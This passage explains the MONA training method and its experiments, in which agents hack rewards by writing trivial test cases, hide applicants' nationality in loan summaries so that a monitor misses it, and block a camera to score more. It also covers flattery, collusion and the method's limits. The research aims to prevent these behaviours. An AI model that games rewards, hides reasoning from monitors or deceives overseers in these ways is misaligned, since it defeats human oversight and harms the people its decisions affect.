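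Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval term A equals the expected value of the next state under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent, because the objective is then the Bellman equation. Both results measure performance by the stated reward. If that reward is mistaken, the optimal expert exploits the mistake, and approval based on the expert's value function would train the agent to do the same. MONA prevents this only if the overseer's approval does not reproduce the values that the mistaken reward implies.

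#### Three tests

In the first test, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model judged whether the test cases were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The code's reward depended mainly on the share of test cases it passed, with a small penalty for length.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent usually wrote the same trivial test case ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already in order, so its code could return the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent had a lower visible reward but did better on separate tests of whether the code worked. Both methods received the same reward for each step, and the only difference was that under MONA, the reward for the code did not affect how the model learned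 to write test cases.

In the second test, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the "correct" decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

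The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. A monitor that checked for references to nationality gave both agents average penalties below 0.002 out of a possible 1. But when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's decisions often changed. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality.

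The monitor's penalty may have contributed little to this hidden code. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality. The result shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code that a monitor misses, but not that the penalty caused it.

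The third test used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. The agent earned 1 for each box pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. It could earn more by using one box to block the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. If this took 20 steps, it would earn 1.8, compared with 0.94 for pushing in one box in six steps.

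With accurate approval, an agent trained for one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without reward hacking. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked the reward less than one with very noisy approval.

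Another version of this test began with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior, so the method can correct a learned hack as well as prevent one.

These tests support the basic mechanism, but they are small. The two with language models have only two steps, and the programming model had instructions to write bad code so that training had something to improve. Farquhar and colleagues published the code for the grid but could not share some proprietary details of how they trained the language models. They also tried an auction in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried colluding but did not settle on it, so the auction could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

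#### What MONA cannot prevent

MONA rules out some good plans along with bad ones. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback and do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider better monitoring a more sensible first step. They think it could be useful when the reward is unreliable, mistakes are serious and people can no longer detect every hack. They also point out that an agent trained this way can still do better than one that only imitates an expert.

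The method also depends on how the overseer judges actions. She could approve only the actions she would need to finish the task herself, which is safe but restrictive. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer that she predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task. She could also consult better forecasters, for example through a prediction market. But in the loan test, traders might notice the hidden code and predict a high reward without warning her that the agent was cheating.

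Using actual outcomes to improve her judgement can bring the problem back. In another version of the loan test, a fixed copy of the language model made the decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent learned to exploit this fixed model by slanting the summaries so that the model rejected English applicants. This did not require the agent to coordinate with its own later decisions.

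MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming test, the agent could have written code that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer. A chatbot can flatter its users to get a high rating in a single reply. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action she is judging. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hacks within one step are often easier to detect, and advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They acknowledge that this could severely constrain a very capable agent, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

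A compromise is to count real rewards for a few steps and use approval after that. In the grid, longer horizons remained safe when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, because the hack then took more steps. But a designer usually does not know how long the shortest hack is. A longer horizon can also lower the return. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

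An agent may still make harmful plans after training removes the incentive for them. It could take the first step of a hack by accident because that step is rewarded for another reason, though Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. Richard Ngo has also raised the concern that a model trained one step at a time might still learn to plan ahead internally. MONA does not reward such planning for its later results, but it does not prevent it, and a language model may have learned to plan before this training begins.
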